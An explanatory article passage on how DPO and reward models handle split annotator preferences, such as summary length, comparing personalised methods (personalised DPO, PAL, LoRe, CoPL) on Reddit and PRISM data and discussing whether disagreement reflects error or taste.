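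The trained policy can produce short summaries much more often than the 60 to 40 split in the votes would suggest, even when the reward model has learned that split correctly. If the reference policy writes both kinds of summary equally often, the odds of a short summary from the trained policy are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. Short summaries then make up 60% of its output when β is 1 and 98% when β is 0.1.

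If 60% of readers prefer short summaries and 40% prefer long ones, a model that always writes short summaries satisfies 60% of readers. A model that writes short summaries 60% of the time and long ones otherwise would satisfy readers only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, although the minority would sometimes get what it wants. Letting readers set the length would satisfy everyone in this example.

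A medium-length compromise does badly too. Even if everyone ranks it second, the 60% still prefer the short summary. If annotators compare all three lengths equally often, a Bradley-Terry model scores the short, medium and full summaries at about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. With β at 0.1, the policy then writes 93% short summaries and 6% medium ones. Because the votes record which summary each person prefers but not how strongly, a mild majority preference outweighs a strong minority one.

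A single model is also less accurate for the minority. In the example, its prediction of 60% is 40 points off for the majority, who always want short summaries, and 60 points off for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the model's error for the minority is larger in general and grows with the size of the majority.

One experiment demonstrated the problem using real annotator identities from the Reddit data but invented preferences. It replaced the choices of the ten annotators with the most comparisons, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. A model trained with ordinary DPO then predicted only 25% of the minority's choices. A model that also received the annotator's identity predicted about 90% of the choices in both groups.

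### Models that know who is choosing

Li and colleagues' personalised DPO learns a short block of numbers for each annotator and feeds it to the language model before the post, in the same form as words. The block is the sum of a part that all annotators share and a personal offset. Half of the loss uses the annotator's own block, and half uses the shared part alone. For readers about whom the system has no information, the model later uses only the shared part and behaves much like ordinary DPO.

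In the Reddit test, the model wrote long summaries for the seven annotators and empty ones for the other three. This was correct for the invented preferences, since no summary is shorter than an empty one. The same behavior is a risk with real data, because people who prefer shorter summaries do so only within limits, which their choices may never reveal.

The other main approach infers groups or shared dimensions of taste. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each summary as a point in a learned space and each annotator as an ideal point in that space. An annotator tends to prefer the summary closer to their ideal point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by all annotators, so the model only has to learn a new set of weights for a new annotator.

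Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same kind of mixture with scores. If $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are shared reward functions, the reward for annotator $i$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

One function might come to reward brevity and another coverage, although nobody specifies this in advance. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps this formula but also learns the starting weights. During training, the method adjusts an annotator's weights using a tenth of their comparisons and tests the result on the rest. It then updates the starting weights and the shared functions so that this adjustment works better, with more emphasis on annotators whose choices are hard to predict.

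*CoPL* (2025) uses similarities between users to learn from few labels per person. In its tests on chatbot data in which users' preferences conflict, a single reward model predicted 74.5% of choices on pairs where users agreed and 49.9%, no better than guessing, on controversial pairs. The single model's accuracy over all pairs was 61.8%, compared with 63.8% for *CoPL*.

Another option, which Furuta and colleagues mention but don't test, is a distributional reward model. It gives each summary a range of possible scores and doesn't need annotator identities. It could show that readers disagree about full summaries, but not which readers want them.

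### What identities add on the Reddit data

Two of these projects tested their methods on the real choices of identified Reddit annotators, and both found small gains. Chen, Rege and colleagues' method was 59.3% accurate with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. On the same data, a larger personalised model by Li and colleagues was 61.7% accurate for annotators it had seen in training and 60.7% for new ones.

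The PAL model was small, with about 594,000 trained parameters on top of a general sentence encoder, so it may have missed subtle differences. But it did find differences in taste when the researchers added artificial colour preferences to image comparisons. Its accuracy there rose from 75.4% with a single preference to 95.2%.

Cai and colleagues ran a stronger test on the 40 Reddit annotators who had labelled at least 50 pairs. They trained models on half of the annotators, with 100 or 150 pairs each, and gave each model 50 pairs from each annotator in the other half. The table shows average accuracy over 20 random splits of the annotators.

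| Method | Known annotators, 100 pairs | New annotators | Known annotators, 150 pairs | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 67.8% | 67.8% | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 65.8% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 68.1% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, older text features | 68.7% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Cai and colleagues, newer text features | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 69.8% |

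In the last row, the method has an additional advantage because its text features come from a newer reward model than the one most competing methods use. With the older features, personalisation adds 0.9 to 1.3 points.

If two equal groups of annotators have opposite tastes on some of the pairs, a single model predicts half of those choices correctly. A perfect personalised model predicts 83% of them correctly if annotators also make errors at the 17% flip rate. By this rough calculation, a one-point gain in overall accuracy from personalisation implies that taste decides about 3% of the pairs, which would account for only 1 or 2 points of the 28% disagreement.

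This is a lower bound, because no method can detect every difference in taste from 50 to 150 choices. If someone has no preference about length, the share of short summaries they pick in 50 choices has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a mild preference would be hard to distinguish from chance. The 40 annotators had labelled about 3,750 pairs each, and a test that trained on most of each annotator's pairs could give a much better estimate.

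Many other datasets have the opposite problem, with many people and few choices from each. Cai and colleagues removed users with fewer than six conversations from PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations. This left 1,287 users, and the average user has only six conversations. A single reward model reached 64.4% on this data. LoRe reached 63.0% and PAL 61.5%, so trying to learn individual tastes from this little data made their predictions worse. Cai and colleagues' method reached 65.3% with the newer features.

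Li and colleagues report better results on PRISM for generated answers, with versions of personalised DPO winning 62 to 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. However, this test had only 76 samples, counted ties as wins for both sides, and used GPT-4o to play the role of each user. AI judges can be a poor substitute for people in judging personalised answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave personalised chatbot answers an average rating of 4.02, compared with 3.18 from human annotators, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.38.

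### Error or information

Whether a split vote contains errors depends partly on why a project hires annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide what a system should do, for example as representatives of the public. A vote that differs from the designers' judgement is an error if annotators are meant to extend that judgement. If they have authority instead, minority votes are legitimate and the developer needs a fair way to take them into account.

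The Reddit project mostly fits the first role, since its researchers took their own judgement as the standard. They also resolved most of their disagreements through discussion. Fixed differences of taste would be harder to settle this way, so many of the original disagreements were probably due to oversights or different readings of the post.

Training on how annotators' votes split also teaches the model their oversights. Suppose 17% of annotators miss a false statement and choose the summary that contains it. Soft labels would teach the model a log-odds margin of 1.6 against that summary, even though the written criteria clearly favor the other one. The model still ranks the two correctly, so the harm is limited. An annotator-specific model is riskier because, if one annotator regularly misses false statements, it can mistake this for a preference and produce more false statements for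 anyone it matches with that annotator.

However, the small gains from using annotator identities on the Reddit data don't show that readers of summaries have similar tastes. OpenAI selected and instructed its annotators to judge as the researchers did, so the dataset is poorly suited to measuring differences in taste. Chen, Rege and colleagues argue that strict instructions of this kind lead annotators to reproduce the designers' criteria instead of revealing what people prefer.

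Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but wrote that researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the gold standard where people might disagree about the right behaviour. In such cases, they thought people affected by the technology should help define good behaviour and work as annotators.

Both views can apply to the same pair. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and treating each in the way that suits it. For summaries, a project could ask whether each one contains a false statement and, separately, which one the annotator would rather read. It could correct mistakes on the first question by majority vote or by checking the post, and keep the split on the second. In the 4-to-3 vote on the wedding-dress summaries, a single choice had to cover both a factual error and a difference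 in coverage, so the result doesn't show how many annotators noticed the error.

Using the second answer to personalise summaries would still require information about the reader, who is seldom one of the annotators. The methods of Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues can adapt to a new person, but in the Reddit test they needed 50 comparisons from that person. Few people would make that many to get better summaries, and for a preference as simple as length, asking them directly would be easier and more reliable.
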